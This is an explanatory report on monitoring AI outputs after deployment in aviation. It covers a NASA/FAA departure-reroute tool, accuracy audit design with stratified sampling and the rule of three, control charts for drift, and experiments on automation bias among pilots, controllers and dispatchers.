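# Monitoring AI outputs after deployment in aviation: accuracy audits and human review

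## What it means to monitor AI outputs after deployment

Monitoring AI outputs after deployment means checking whether an AI system's results are correct while it is in everyday use. In aviation, these outputs include route suggestions for airline dispatchers, alerts for pilots, transcripts of radio calls, and marks on images of engine blades or passengers' bags. People act on them, often within minutes, and an error can waste fuel or time or, in some uses, kill people. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines a system as deployed once it is in at least partial working operation. By that definition, a field trial with real flights already needs monitoring.

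### One suggestion, step by step

NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and three US airlines built a tool that suggests new routes for flights waiting to depart, and its developers have published a description of how its parts work together. Around Dallas, departing aircraft leave the local airspace through sixteen fixed points on its boundary, called departure fixes. Storms can slow or stop traffic through some of these fixes, causing queues on the ground. A longer route through a different fix may let a flight take off sooner.

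*Machine Learning Airport Surface Model*, by Coupe, Amblard and colleagues, describes the steps that lead to each rerouting suggestion. Software merges data feeds that can conflict about the same flight. One model predicts the airport's configuration, meaning which runways are in use and in which direction. A runway model uses that prediction as input, and a taxi-time model uses the runway model's output. Every 30 seconds, a scheduler combines the results into an estimated take-off time for the filed route and for each alternative that the airline is willing to fly. If an alternative saves more minutes than the airline's threshold, the flight appears on the dispatcher's screen as a candidate for rerouting.

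If the runway model picks a runway that contradicts the direction in which the airport is currently operating, a simple rule overrides it. An error that gets past this rule shifts the predicted taxi and take-off times, and may produce a candidate reroute that offers no real saving. The dispatcher can ignore the candidate, and air traffic control can refuse it if the dispatcher requests it. Dispatchers and controllers filter out most candidates. NASA (2023) counted 1,038, of which airlines requested 102 and controllers approved 41. A flight that does depart on the longer route may burn extra fuel for no benefit. A nightly job then compares predictions with what the aircraft actually did, which is too late to help that flight but allows the model to be corrected.

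A false alarm is a case the system flagged but should not have, such as a reroute suggestion that would have saved nothing. A miss is a case the system should have flagged but did not, such as a delayed flight that had a better route but never appeared on the screen. Dispatchers and controllers start from the flights the system shows them, so they can easily stop false alarms but have trouble noticing misses.

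### Why approval before service is not enough

In September 2024, an FAA safety panel met in Houston to judge whether the tool would be safe to use in the local airspace. According to NASA, the panel found no significant risk and approved operational use on 15 October. Such a panel can judge a design, a procedure and the results of past trials, but it can't know how often the tool will be wrong two years later.

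No test set contains every combination of weather, traffic and closures. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), gives this limit as a main reason for monitoring. In the Dallas trial, for example, construction left Love Field, the area's second airport, with a single runway in use for most of the 2022 evaluation, which made predicting the runway trivial. An accuracy figure from those months would have been high but useless as a guide to performance with more runways open, so Coupe and colleagues left the airport out of that comparison.

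Conditions also change after testing ends. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct answers, that can make a fixed model less accurate. Naveed and colleagues call a change in the inputs data drift and a change in the relation concept drift. If an airline adds a bank of evening departures, the runway model receives an unfamiliar mix of flights, which is data drift. If controllers start sending northbound departures to a different runway, the same flight plan now has a different correct answer, which is concept drift. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (2021) compares several ways of handling drift and reports that, where drift is frequent, retraining produces better models than training only once. However, retraining complicates oversight because the retrained model is no longer the one that the safety panel examined.

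Users' behavior also changes. A dispatcher new to the tool may check each suggestion against the weather chart, but after a few hundred good ones may glance only at the predicted saving before accepting. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output or to overlook problems it fails to flag. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, warns of under-trust as well as over-trust. People who have experienced many false alarms may dismiss a correct one.

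Approval rates alone can't show whether a tool's suggestions have improved or its users' behaviour has changed. *Quality of Candidate Flights and Submission Prediction in Collaborative Digital Departure Reroute*, by Youlton, Amblard and Coupe, reports that airlines at Dallas/Fort Worth requested 107 of 927 candidate reroutes between April 2022 and March 2023. NASA's *Digital Flight Rerouting Capability* gives 3,870 candidates and an airline approval rate of 62% for Houston in fiscal year 2025. The suggestions may have improved, dispatchers may have become more willing to approve them, Houston's airspace may suit the tool better, or the two figures may not count the same thing.

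### Where the correct answer comes from

Measuring errors directly requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to compare an output with. In aviation, ground truth comes from later events, physical inspection, expert judgement or an independent sensor.

The easiest way to check an output is usually to compare it with what happens later. A runway prediction can be checked within minutes or hours, when the aircraft takes off and surveillance data record which runway it used. This let Coupe and colleagues score predictions for 127,898 departures from Dallas/Fort Worth in one season. Their model predicted the right runway 93.2% of the time, against 94.2% for the older system, which had the advantage of using controllers' plans for assigning runways. Such scores are trustworthy as long as the output does not influence the event. If controllers began to follow the predictions, the predictions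 would look accurate for that reason alone. Conversely, a correct warning of engine failure can look wrong because a mechanic who replaces the suspect part prevents the failure.

Some predictions can't be checked against an outcome because the predicted event doesn't happen. The taxi-time model predicts how long an aircraft would take to reach the runway with nothing in its way, but most aircraft do meet other traffic. Coupe and colleagues could only compare their predictions with the older system's. The two differed by about a minute and a half on average, and there was no way to tell which was more accurate. So they judged the taxi times indirectly, by checking the predicted take-off times that depend on them. At Dallas/Fort Worth, 63.7% of those predictions were within five minutes of the actual take-off time.

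The quality of a reroute is even harder to judge, since a flight takes one route and nobody observes the delay it would have had on the other. Youlton and colleagues used the airline's decision to request a reroute as a stand-in for quality. They acknowledge that this measure is weak because the tool ignored weather further along the route, so a dispatcher could have good reason to reject a suggestion with a large predicted saving. They also fitted a scoring formula to one summer's decisions. It matched the pattern of requests closely that summer (an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly over the following six months (0.22). Chance could account for much of the drop, since there were only 63 requests in the first period and 44 in the second.

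Physical inspection is a more conclusive way to check AI outputs about hardware. When software marks a possible crack in an engine blade, a technician can remove the blade and test it. This may take hours if the aircraft is already in the workshop, or months if the part stays in service until its next overhaul. Inspection methods can also miss defects, but selective checking is the larger problem. Workshops rarely strip parts that the software passed as sound, so they find false alarms but don't discover misses until a later inspection or a failure.

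For transcripts, images and written reports, the reference answer usually comes from an expert, who can listen, look or read again. An expert can give an answer within minutes, though a careful audit may take weeks. Experts disagree on hard cases, and those who have already seen the AI output may be influenced by it. In a sound audit, the experts therefore don't see the AI output, and at least two of them judge the difficult items separately.

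An independent sensor is the fastest way to check an AI output. For example, a satellite position can show within a second whether a camera system has placed the runway correctly. The reliability of this check depends on the sensor's own error and on whether the sensor is independent of the system being checked. If the camera system also uses the satellite position, one fault can give both the same wrong answer.

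### Four ways to check

An airline, airport or maintenance shop can review every AI output, audit a sample, monitor outputs automatically, or wait for reports of problems. Each method finds errors that the others tend to miss.

With a human in the loop, a person must review or approve every output before it takes effect. This is the only human check that can stop an error before it causes harm. Airline dispatch has a strong form of it. US dispatchers hold FAA licences and share legal responsibility for a flight's safety with its pilots, according to Fortune (2021), so they have good reason to examine a tool's suggestions closely. Alaska Airlines' dispatchers use a route-planning tool called Flyways, and in an early trial they accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to FLYING's *Alaska Airlines Optimizes Traffic Flow Using Artificial Intelligence*.

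EASA writes that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The person also needs training, time and a workable way to override the AI. EASA also suggests that software tools may not need formal qualification if their outputs receive full and independent verification. A manager at Alaska Airlines told OPB that Flyways gathers weather, traffic and other information into one package for the dispatcher. This is convenient, but a dispatcher who sees the weather only through the tool cannot easily catch an error in its weather data, so that check would not be fully independent.

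In an accuracy audit, auditors compare a planned sample of outputs with ground truth to estimate how often and how the system errs. If the sample includes unflagged outputs, they can find cases the system should have flagged, which reviewers who see only flagged cases almost never do. An audit does not stop individual errors, and it can miss rare ones, since a fault that occurs once in 50,000 outputs will probably not turn up in a sample of 500. The sample size needed depends on how rare the errors are and how precise the estimate has to be.

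Automatic monitoring covers every output with little extra effort. For the Dallas runway model, Coupe and colleagues tracked accuracy separately for predictions with correct inputs and predictions with at least one wrong input, such as when a flight left through a different fix than expected. In a snapshot of 96 predictions, accuracy was 87.9% with correct inputs (eight errors in 66) and 81.5% with a wrong one (five in 27). These numbers are too small to prove much, but engineers can use the split to judge whether to suspect the model or its input data. Where ground truth is late or missing, software can only track proxies, such as whether inputs still resemble the training data. Naveed and colleagues describe this as common practice. It works for data drift but can miss concept drift completely, because controllers can change how they assign runways while the flight plans look exactly as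 before.

Incident reports come from people who noticed something wrong, so they can describe a failure that nobody thought to measure, along with the circumstances and what the crew or controller did next. They don't give an error rate, because they leave out errors that nobody noticed or that seemed too minor to write up. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained of weak incentives to report AI incidents and confusion about where to send the reports. These problems are less severe in aviation than in most industries.

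### The channels aviation already has

The broadest of them is the safety management system, the process by which an aviation organisation identifies hazards, controls risks and checks that the controls work. The American rules, *Safety Management Systems* in the online federal code (eCFR), require a safety policy, risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. An airline must analyse the hazards of any new system before relying on it, and again when it revises the system. Once the system is running, the airline must monitor its operations, watch for changes in the operating environment, carry out audits, investigate incidents and give employees a confidential way to report problems without reprisal. These requirements can be applied to an AI tool without any new law, but they don't specify how many outputs to check or what error rate is acceptable.

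International standards follow the same approach. *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, extends the requirement for safety management systems to international operators of remotely piloted aircraft and to certified heliports from 26 November 2026. It lets each country decide whether to apply the requirement to ground-handling companies, so an AI system that guides baggage loaders or tugs may not be covered.

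Occurrence reporting carries information beyond the organisation. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), front-line staff must report occurrences that pose a significant risk to aviation safety, and they can report others voluntarily. SKYbrary's entry *Regulation 376/2014* adds that the rules cover analysis and follow-up. National authorities then pass the most serious findings to EASA. A bad AI route suggestion that a dispatcher rejects has endangered nobody, so it would normally enter the system only if the dispatcher chose to report it. Such near misses would be especially valuable to an AI monitoring programme.

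Two other forms of monitoring focus on the aircraft. In flight data monitoring, airlines routinely analyse recorded flights for events such as unstable approaches and hard landings. The recordings show what the aircraft did, so they help assess an AI output only if someone also logged what the system displayed at that moment. Continued airworthiness is the process of keeping a certified design safe throughout its life. Manufacturers collect reports of failures and defects, and regulators can order every operator of the type to inspect or modify its aircraft. This regime would cover a vision system in the cockpit but not a dispatch tool in the operations centre.

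### Who is responsible for what

The manufacturer is responsible for the design, which includes defining what the system is for and the conditions in which it works, and for correcting faults that appear across the fleet. US companies that hold both the design approval and the production approval for a product must have a safety management system running by 28 May 2027, and must send the FAA a summary of confidential employee reports every six months. The operator, whether an airline, an airport or a maintenance organisation, is responsible for how its staff use the system and for monitoring the results. The regulator approves, inspects, audits and can order changes. ICAO states that its safety management standards do not transfer the operator's responsibilities to the state, so an airline cannot use an approval as proof that its tool still works.

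Software suppliers fit awkwardly into this division. The American rules apply to holders of, and applicants for, particular certificates and authorisations, and do not cover a company that only sells dispatch software. Yet the supplier has the model, the training data and often the logs, while the airline knows what happened to the flight. Rao and colleagues describe the same split in other industries, where developers may not learn how customers use a model unless the customers tell them. An airline that identifies a hazard must notify any outside party that contributes to the safety of its services and could fix the problem, which would include the supplier. A supplier without a certificate has no matching duty under the rules, so the airline's contract would have to require access to logs and notice of every model update.

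Air traffic control in the United States complicates the division further, because the FAA both runs the service and regulates aviation. When its controllers use an AI tool, the FAA must monitor the outputs as the operator and judge whether that monitoring is good enough as the regulator.

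## Designing an accuracy audit

Safety management rules leave airlines to decide how many AI outputs to check and how many errors to tolerate. An accuracy audit expresses both decisions as numbers. Auditors define an error, choose a population of outputs, and draw a sample. People then judge the sampled cases without seeing the AI's answers. The auditors estimate the error rates, compare them with a limit set in advance, and act on the result.

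In a hypothetical maintenance organisation, mechanics write 20,000 log entries a month. An AI tool reads them all and flags 1,000 as safety-relevant. Engineers read the flagged entries the same day, but nobody looks at the other 19,000 unless a fault recurs. The organisation wants to know how many safety-relevant entries the tool misses.

### Defining errors and drawing the sample

To count false alarms and misses, the auditors need a written definition of "safety-relevant" that two engineers would usually apply the same way, with rulings on borderline cases. For example, a torn seat cover might not count, while a seat-belt buckle that sticks would.

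Auditors also need to grade errors by severity, because missing a sticky buckle matters less than missing a recurring hydraulic leak. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft, sorts failures into five classes, from those with no effect on safety to those that kill several people. The guidance covers systems installed on aircraft, not maintenance office software, but auditors could borrow its classes.

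The population is the set of outputs that the result will describe. Here it is all 20,000 entries from one month, including any that the tool failed to process. If the auditors leave out entries with abbreviations or poor spelling, they will probably overestimate the tool's accuracy. They should also record which version of the tool produced each output. If the supplier updated the model mid-month, a single error rate would combine the results of two different versions.

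Suppose the engineers have time to review 800 entries. A simple random sample would contain about 40 flagged entries, since the tool flags one in twenty. If 32 of those flags were correct, the estimated precision would be 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 64% and 91%. The auditors instead use stratified sampling. They divide the entries into groups (strata) and draw a random sample from each, taking 200 flagged entries and 600 unflagged ones. If 160 of the 200 flags are correct, the plausible range for precision narrows to between 74% and 85%.

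### Reviewing without seeing the AI's answer

The auditors remove the tool's flags, shuffle the 800 entries together and give them to engineers who did not handle them the first time. If the 600 unflagged entries came in a separate pile, an engineer would soon guess that the tool had not flagged them.

Reviewers' mistakes can distort the result when true cases are rare. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.5% of harmless entries as safety-relevant, they will report about three misses among 600 unflagged entries even if the tool missed nothing. A second engineer should therefore re-read every apparent miss, along with some of the entries the first reviewer passed as harmless, since correcting only the wrongly reported misses would make the tool look better than it is. It is also worth recording how often the two agree, because the reviewers' accuracy limits the audit's.

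### Estimating the error rates

In the invented audit, the reviewers find that 160 of the 200 flagged entries and 3 of the 600 unflagged ones are safety-relevant. The auditors then scale each count up to the full size of its group.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the month | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Entries reviewed | 200 | 600 |
| Safety-relevant entries in the sample | 160 (80%) | 3 (0.5%) |
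| Estimated safety-relevant entries in the month | 800 | 95 |
| Estimated errors in the month | 200 false alarms | 95 misses |

The tool made an estimated 295 errors in 20,000 entries, so its overall accuracy is about 98.5%. Its sensitivity, the share of safety-relevant entries it flagged, is 800 out of 895, or about 89%.

The high accuracy figure is almost meaningless here because only 895 entries, or 4.5%, are safety-relevant. A tool that never flagged anything would be 95.5% accurate. Sensitivity is the more useful measure when the concern is missed hazards.

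Scaling up is essential because the auditors sampled the two groups at different rates. Each reviewed flagged entry represents five entries in the month, and each reviewed unflagged entry represents about 32. Pooling the sample without scaling would suggest that the AI flagged 160 of 163 safety-relevant entries, a sensitivity of 98%.

Even the correct estimate of 89% is imprecise, because it depends on only three misses. Another random sample might easily have contained one or six. The 95% interval for 3 in 600 runs from about 0.10% to 1.45%. An interval calculated this way would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated audits. Across 19,000 entries, that range means 20 to 276 misses, so sensitivity could be between about 74% and 98%. Uncertainty about the flagged entries has much less effect. If 740 or 850 flags were correct instead of 800, and the misses stayed at 95, sensitivity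 would still be between 88% and 90%.

The auditors should therefore review more unflagged entries to narrow the range. If they found 12 misses in 2,400 entries, the miss rate would be the same, but sensitivity would lie between about 83% and 94%. Reviewing four times as many entries roughly halves the width of the range. Dividing the unflagged entries further may require less review. If the tool gives each entry a score, misses may cluster just below the cut-off, and the auditors can sample that group heavily. They still need to sample some entries with low scores, or they will never find the hazards that the tool scored far below the cut-off. Random sampling may find no true cases of very rare hazards, so the organisation may have to plant known cases in the normal workload, a method called seeded testing.

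### What happens if nobody checks the unflagged entries

Many organisations would review only the flagged entries, since engineers have to read those anyway. They would learn that 80% of flags are correct, but not how many safety-relevant entries the tool missed. This causes verification bias, the distortion that arises when a system's output determines which cases people check. If the auditors calculated sensitivity from the checked cases alone, they would always get 100%, because the tool had flagged every safety-relevant entry they saw. Workshops that strip only suspect engine parts have the same problem.

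Verification bias can also make a worsening tool appear to improve. Suppose the supplier raises the cut-off so that the tool flags only 500 entries, 475 of them correctly. Precision rises from 80% to 95%, and the engineers notice fewer false alarms. But if the month still contains 895 safety-relevant entries, sensitivity has fallen from 89% to 53%.

### Setting a threshold and acting on it

Before it sees the figures, the organisation should decide what result would make it act, while nobody has a reason to argue for a convenient limit. Suppose it requires a sensitivity of at least 85%. The estimate of 89% is above that limit, but the interval extends down to 74%, so the audit has not shown that the tool meets the requirement.

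A stricter rule would pass the tool only if the whole interval lies above 85%. With 600 unflagged entries, that rule is too harsh, because a single miss would lower the bottom of the interval to about 82%. The tool would pass only if the reviewers found no misses, and even a tool with a true sensitivity of 98% would fail about 45% of the time. The organisation has to choose the threshold and the sample size together, and may need a larger sample if it wants strong proof. It can also set a separate rule for severe errors, such as investigating any missed entry in the hazardous class whatever the overall rate.

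Possible responses include lowering the tool's cut-off, returning to an earlier version, restricting the tool to types of entry it handles well, or suspending it. Lowering the cut-off catches more hazards but gives the engineers more false alarms to read. After any change, the auditors need a fresh sample. They should also look for more of the estimated 95 misses, starting with entries similar to the three they found.

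Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They found that software now does much of the work of detecting and reporting problems, but people still do much of the work of setting up monitors, investigating alarms and deciding how to respond.

### How much a clean audit proves

Sometimes reviewers find no errors. This doesn't mean that the error rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true error rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest plausible p is the one at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

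(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an audit finds no errors in 300 checks, the error rate is probably below 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and said it was valid for samples of more than 30.

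In the maintenance example, checking 600 unflagged entries and finding no misses would put an upper limit of 0.5% on the miss rate. At that limit, the system could still miss 95 entries a month and have a sensitivity of 89%, the same as the estimate from the audit that found three misses. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, reviewers would need to check about 30,000 entries without finding a miss. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. If they found one miss, they would need to check about 47,000 entries in total.

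The rule assumes that the checks are a random sample of the conditions that matter. Three hundred clean checks in July are weak evidence of accuracy in January. Three hundred consecutive video frames from one landing are nearly identical, so they may provide little more evidence than one check. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every error in the outputs they check.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that a cautious upper bound can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations. An airline that found no errors in 300 checks and treated the 1% upper bound as the expected error rate could hire far too many reviewers, or reject a tool that is better than the manual process. They prefer to combine the new sample with what is already known, such as the record of similar systems. This makes good use of small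 samples, but it is risky after a model update, since the old version's record may no longer apply.

Aviation requires aircraft systems to be far more reliable than sampling can prove. The FAA guidance limits the average failure rate per flight hour, with stricter limits for failures that have worse consequences. The last two columns of this table apply the rule of three to those limits for a hypothetical fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day.

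| Severity of failure | Allowed rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet to fly them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: significant loss of safety margin | About 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 days |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 27 years |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 2,700 years |

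Error rates per output and failure rates per hour are easy to confuse. A camera system that produces ten outputs a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if one in 10,000 were wrong, it would make three or four errors an hour. Most might be harmless because the next frame corrects them, but an auditor could not tell that from the error rate alone.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about ordinary software. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's figure for catastrophic failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. Running tests faster than real time helps only with systems that receive few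 inputs, and somebody still has to establish the right answer for each test.

Engineers could try to reach such rates by combining two systems. If each failed once in 100,000 hours, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could establish independence at these rates, even for programs written by separate teams. Independence is at least as doubtful for two AI models trained on the same images. The FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can be catastrophic, so it doesn't rely on calculated probabilities alone. An accuracy audit can show that an AI component is good enough for a role in which the design of the rest of the aircraft limits the consequences of its errors.

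### Tracking the error rate from week to week

A single audit measures accuracy over one period. To detect drift, auditors can take a smaller sample every week and plot the results on a control chart, which helps distinguish real changes from chance variation.

Suppose a tool has a long-run error rate of 2%, and reviewers check 100 random outputs a week. They will find two errors on average, but some weeks will have none and others four or five. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, which the statistics guide *P Chart* gives as:

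p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.02 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points and the limit is 6.2%. The chart therefore signals a problem when reviewers find seven or more errors in a week. If the tool's error rate stays at 2%, a false alarm occurs about once every 246 weeks, or nearly five years.

Suppose the error rate doubles to 4%. Reviewers will find four errors in an average week, well below seven. The chance of finding seven or more is only about 10.6% a week, so the average wait is 1/0.106, or about nine weeks, and one time in ten it will be more than 20. If the tool produces 20,000 outputs a month, it will make almost 900 extra errors during an average wait.

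The chart is slow because it judges each week separately. Five errors this week are not counted next week, although five errors a week for several weeks would be strong evidence of a problem. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that charts of this type detect large shifts quickly but are less suited to small ones.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the auditors add the number of errors to a running total and subtract a reference value, setting the total to zero if it would be negative. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends a reference value halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect. Here that is three, halfway between two errors a week (2%) and four (4%). At 2%, the total keeps falling back to zero, while at 4% it rises by about one a week.

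Suppose the auditors set the alarm at a total of five, and the next four weeks bring 4, 5, 3 and 6 errors. The total goes from 1 to 3, stays at 3, and then reaches 6, which triggers the alarm. No single week would have crossed the limit of seven on the ordinary chart. With these settings, the alarm comes an average of about five weeks after the error rate doubles, instead of nine. False alarms are slightly more frequent, at about one in 206 weeks instead of one in 246. Checking 400 outputs a week on the ordinary chart would cut the delay to just over two weeks, but would require four times as much reviewing.

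Research on monitoring medical AI already uses these methods. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes both types of chart for deployed medical AI. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applies cumulative sums to groups of patients in a simulation where the patient mix changes over time.

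Separate charts for subgroups would be useful in aviation too. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring methods, notes that failures often affect only some inputs and don't show up in overall figures. Suppose a new aircraft type accounts for 5% of maintenance entries, and the tool's error rate on them rises from 2% to 20%. The overall rate rises only to 2.9%. A weekly sample of 100 would contain about five entries from the new type, with about one error among them. The auditors would notice the increase sooner if they treated the new type as its own stratum and reviewed more of its entries.

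### Looking for drift without ground truth

Between audits, software can track signals that need no ground truth. It can compare recent inputs with the training data, watch for changes in the outputs (such as the share of entries flagged), or track the model's confidence scores. These signals describe a batch, whereas a runtime monitor checks each input as it arrives.

Checks for changes in a tool's inputs or outputs can raise false alarms because many changes are harmless. In winter, for example, mechanics write more entries about de-icing equipment, but the tool may handle those entries well. If the tool starts flagging more entries, it may be making more mistakes or finding more real defects.

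These signals also miss concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Suppose the organisation decides, after an accident elsewhere, that a certain kind of battery fault is now safety-relevant. A fixed model's outputs and confidence depend only on its inputs. If mechanics keep writing the same entries, none of the signals will change, even though many of the tool's answers are now wrong.

Even detecting a change in the inputs is difficult. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on US census data with five common methods. The population stability index sorts values into bins and compares the bins with a reference. When nothing had changed, it gave alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200. Small batches fill the bins unevenly by chance, so a small airline using this method might need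 to pool several days' data. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, averaged less than half a false-alarm day per month and detected a large shift on up to 90% of the days when one was present. Another method gave very few false alarms but detected almost no shifts.

Singh also reports that a stricter statistical threshold greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results for batches of up to 200 records show the same counts with and without it. The experiment used one dataset and did not test whether the shifts affected a model's accuracy.

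Other recent experiments compare such signals with accuracy, with mixed results. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, every model got worse in each successive period as the inputs changed. The relation between inputs and fraud showed no significant change, so an alarm about the inputs would have been right in this case.

In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and gradually changed the strength of the relations between its variables. A classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but the monitors that worked without correct answers did not reliably raise an alarm.

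*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether measures of reply quality would reveal falling accuracy during long conversations. The consistency of replies from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but the model had lost most of its accuracy long before then. Consistency even rose for part of the conversation because the failing model's replies became more alike. An airline that used steady, coherent text as a sign of quality could be reassured while the model was failing.

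Researchers are trying to build monitors that respond only to harmful changes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method that compares several models that fit the training data equally well. It treats strong disagreement among them on a new batch of data as a sign that the deployed model is more likely to be wrong. The method performed well on image and healthcare data, but its detection rate varied between runs, and its statistical guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data has changed. It would not help with the reclassified battery faults, because the models would have no new inputs to disagree about.

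None of these experiments involved aviation, and few monitoring methods of any kind have a track record in real use. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation and only nine report an evaluation in live production. An airline can still bring its next audit forward when a drift alarm goes off, but the absence of an alarm is not a good reason to postpone one.

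## How well people catch errors in automated advice

Auditors can hide an AI's answer from reviewers, but in everyday work, dispatchers, controllers and pilots usually see the answer before they make their own judgment. Experiments since the 1990s have found that seeing the answer first makes them overlook errors they would otherwise catch. Researchers distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the automation did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

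### Simulated flights with an unreliable aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

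Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

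On average, students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these results. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised the number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67. But its announcements were right for 88 of the 100 events, so a student who always followed them would have scored 88. The students caught about 5.6 of the aid's 12 errors, but lost almost all of that gain by mishandling about five of the events on which it was right.

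Trained pilots, like students, make these errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in flight scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. Some pilots later "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that had not been there. A pilot's incident report that describes an instrument check may therefore be sincere but wrong, so investigators need a recording of what the display showed.

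### Controllers with an imperfect conflict detector

In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers with an aid that detected conflicts, which occur when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. The study simulated a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share decisions about routes. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it.

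Wickens (2021) argues in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* that the more of a task automation does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people tend to cope when it fails. On this view, losing a tool that only highlights possible conflicts between aircraft should be safer than losing one that also resolves them, because the controller stays more involved when using the first.

A recent experiment complicates that prediction. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025), 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task in which the automation failed once. Some had a tool that highlighted conflicts, some had a tool that resolved them, and some had both.

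When only the resolving tool failed, people who also had working highlights noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people with the resolving tool alone, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both tools failed, the miss rate was 15 points higher than with the resolving tool alone. It was 42 points higher among people who had only the highlighting tool when it failed. Bowden and colleagues conclude that participants had relied on the highlights to know where to look. Even a modest aid can therefore cause serious omissions if people use it to decide what to examine.

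### Do newer studies agree?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that wrong advice misleads people, but the size of the effect varies widely. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with members of the public on teaching decisions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made more wrong decisions than those who did not. Overall, the tutors were misled less often than the public. But when the AI gave its reasoning as text, without highlighting the relevant passages, the two groups did not differ significantly.

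*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. It classed 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other as automation bias, meaning the person followed incorrect advice. These figures are much lower than those from Skitka's students, but the tasks differed, and the 2026 experiment did not test for omissions. An airline can't apply a miss rate from any of these studies to its own dispatchers.

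### Why people miss the errors

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed earlier experiments and explained the errors in terms of attention. Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. Checking the automated task less often can be a reasonable way to divide limited attention. If an aid is right 98% of the time, a controller who checks every output will find nothing wrong in 49 out of 50 checks, while other work waits.

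Reviewers often lack the time to check every suggestion properly. If a dispatcher receives 40 suggestions an hour and needs two minutes to check each one, the checks would take 80 minutes, so the dispatcher has to shorten or skip some. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Dispatchers may likewise accept more bad reroutes if accepting one takes a single click but rejecting it requires a written reason.

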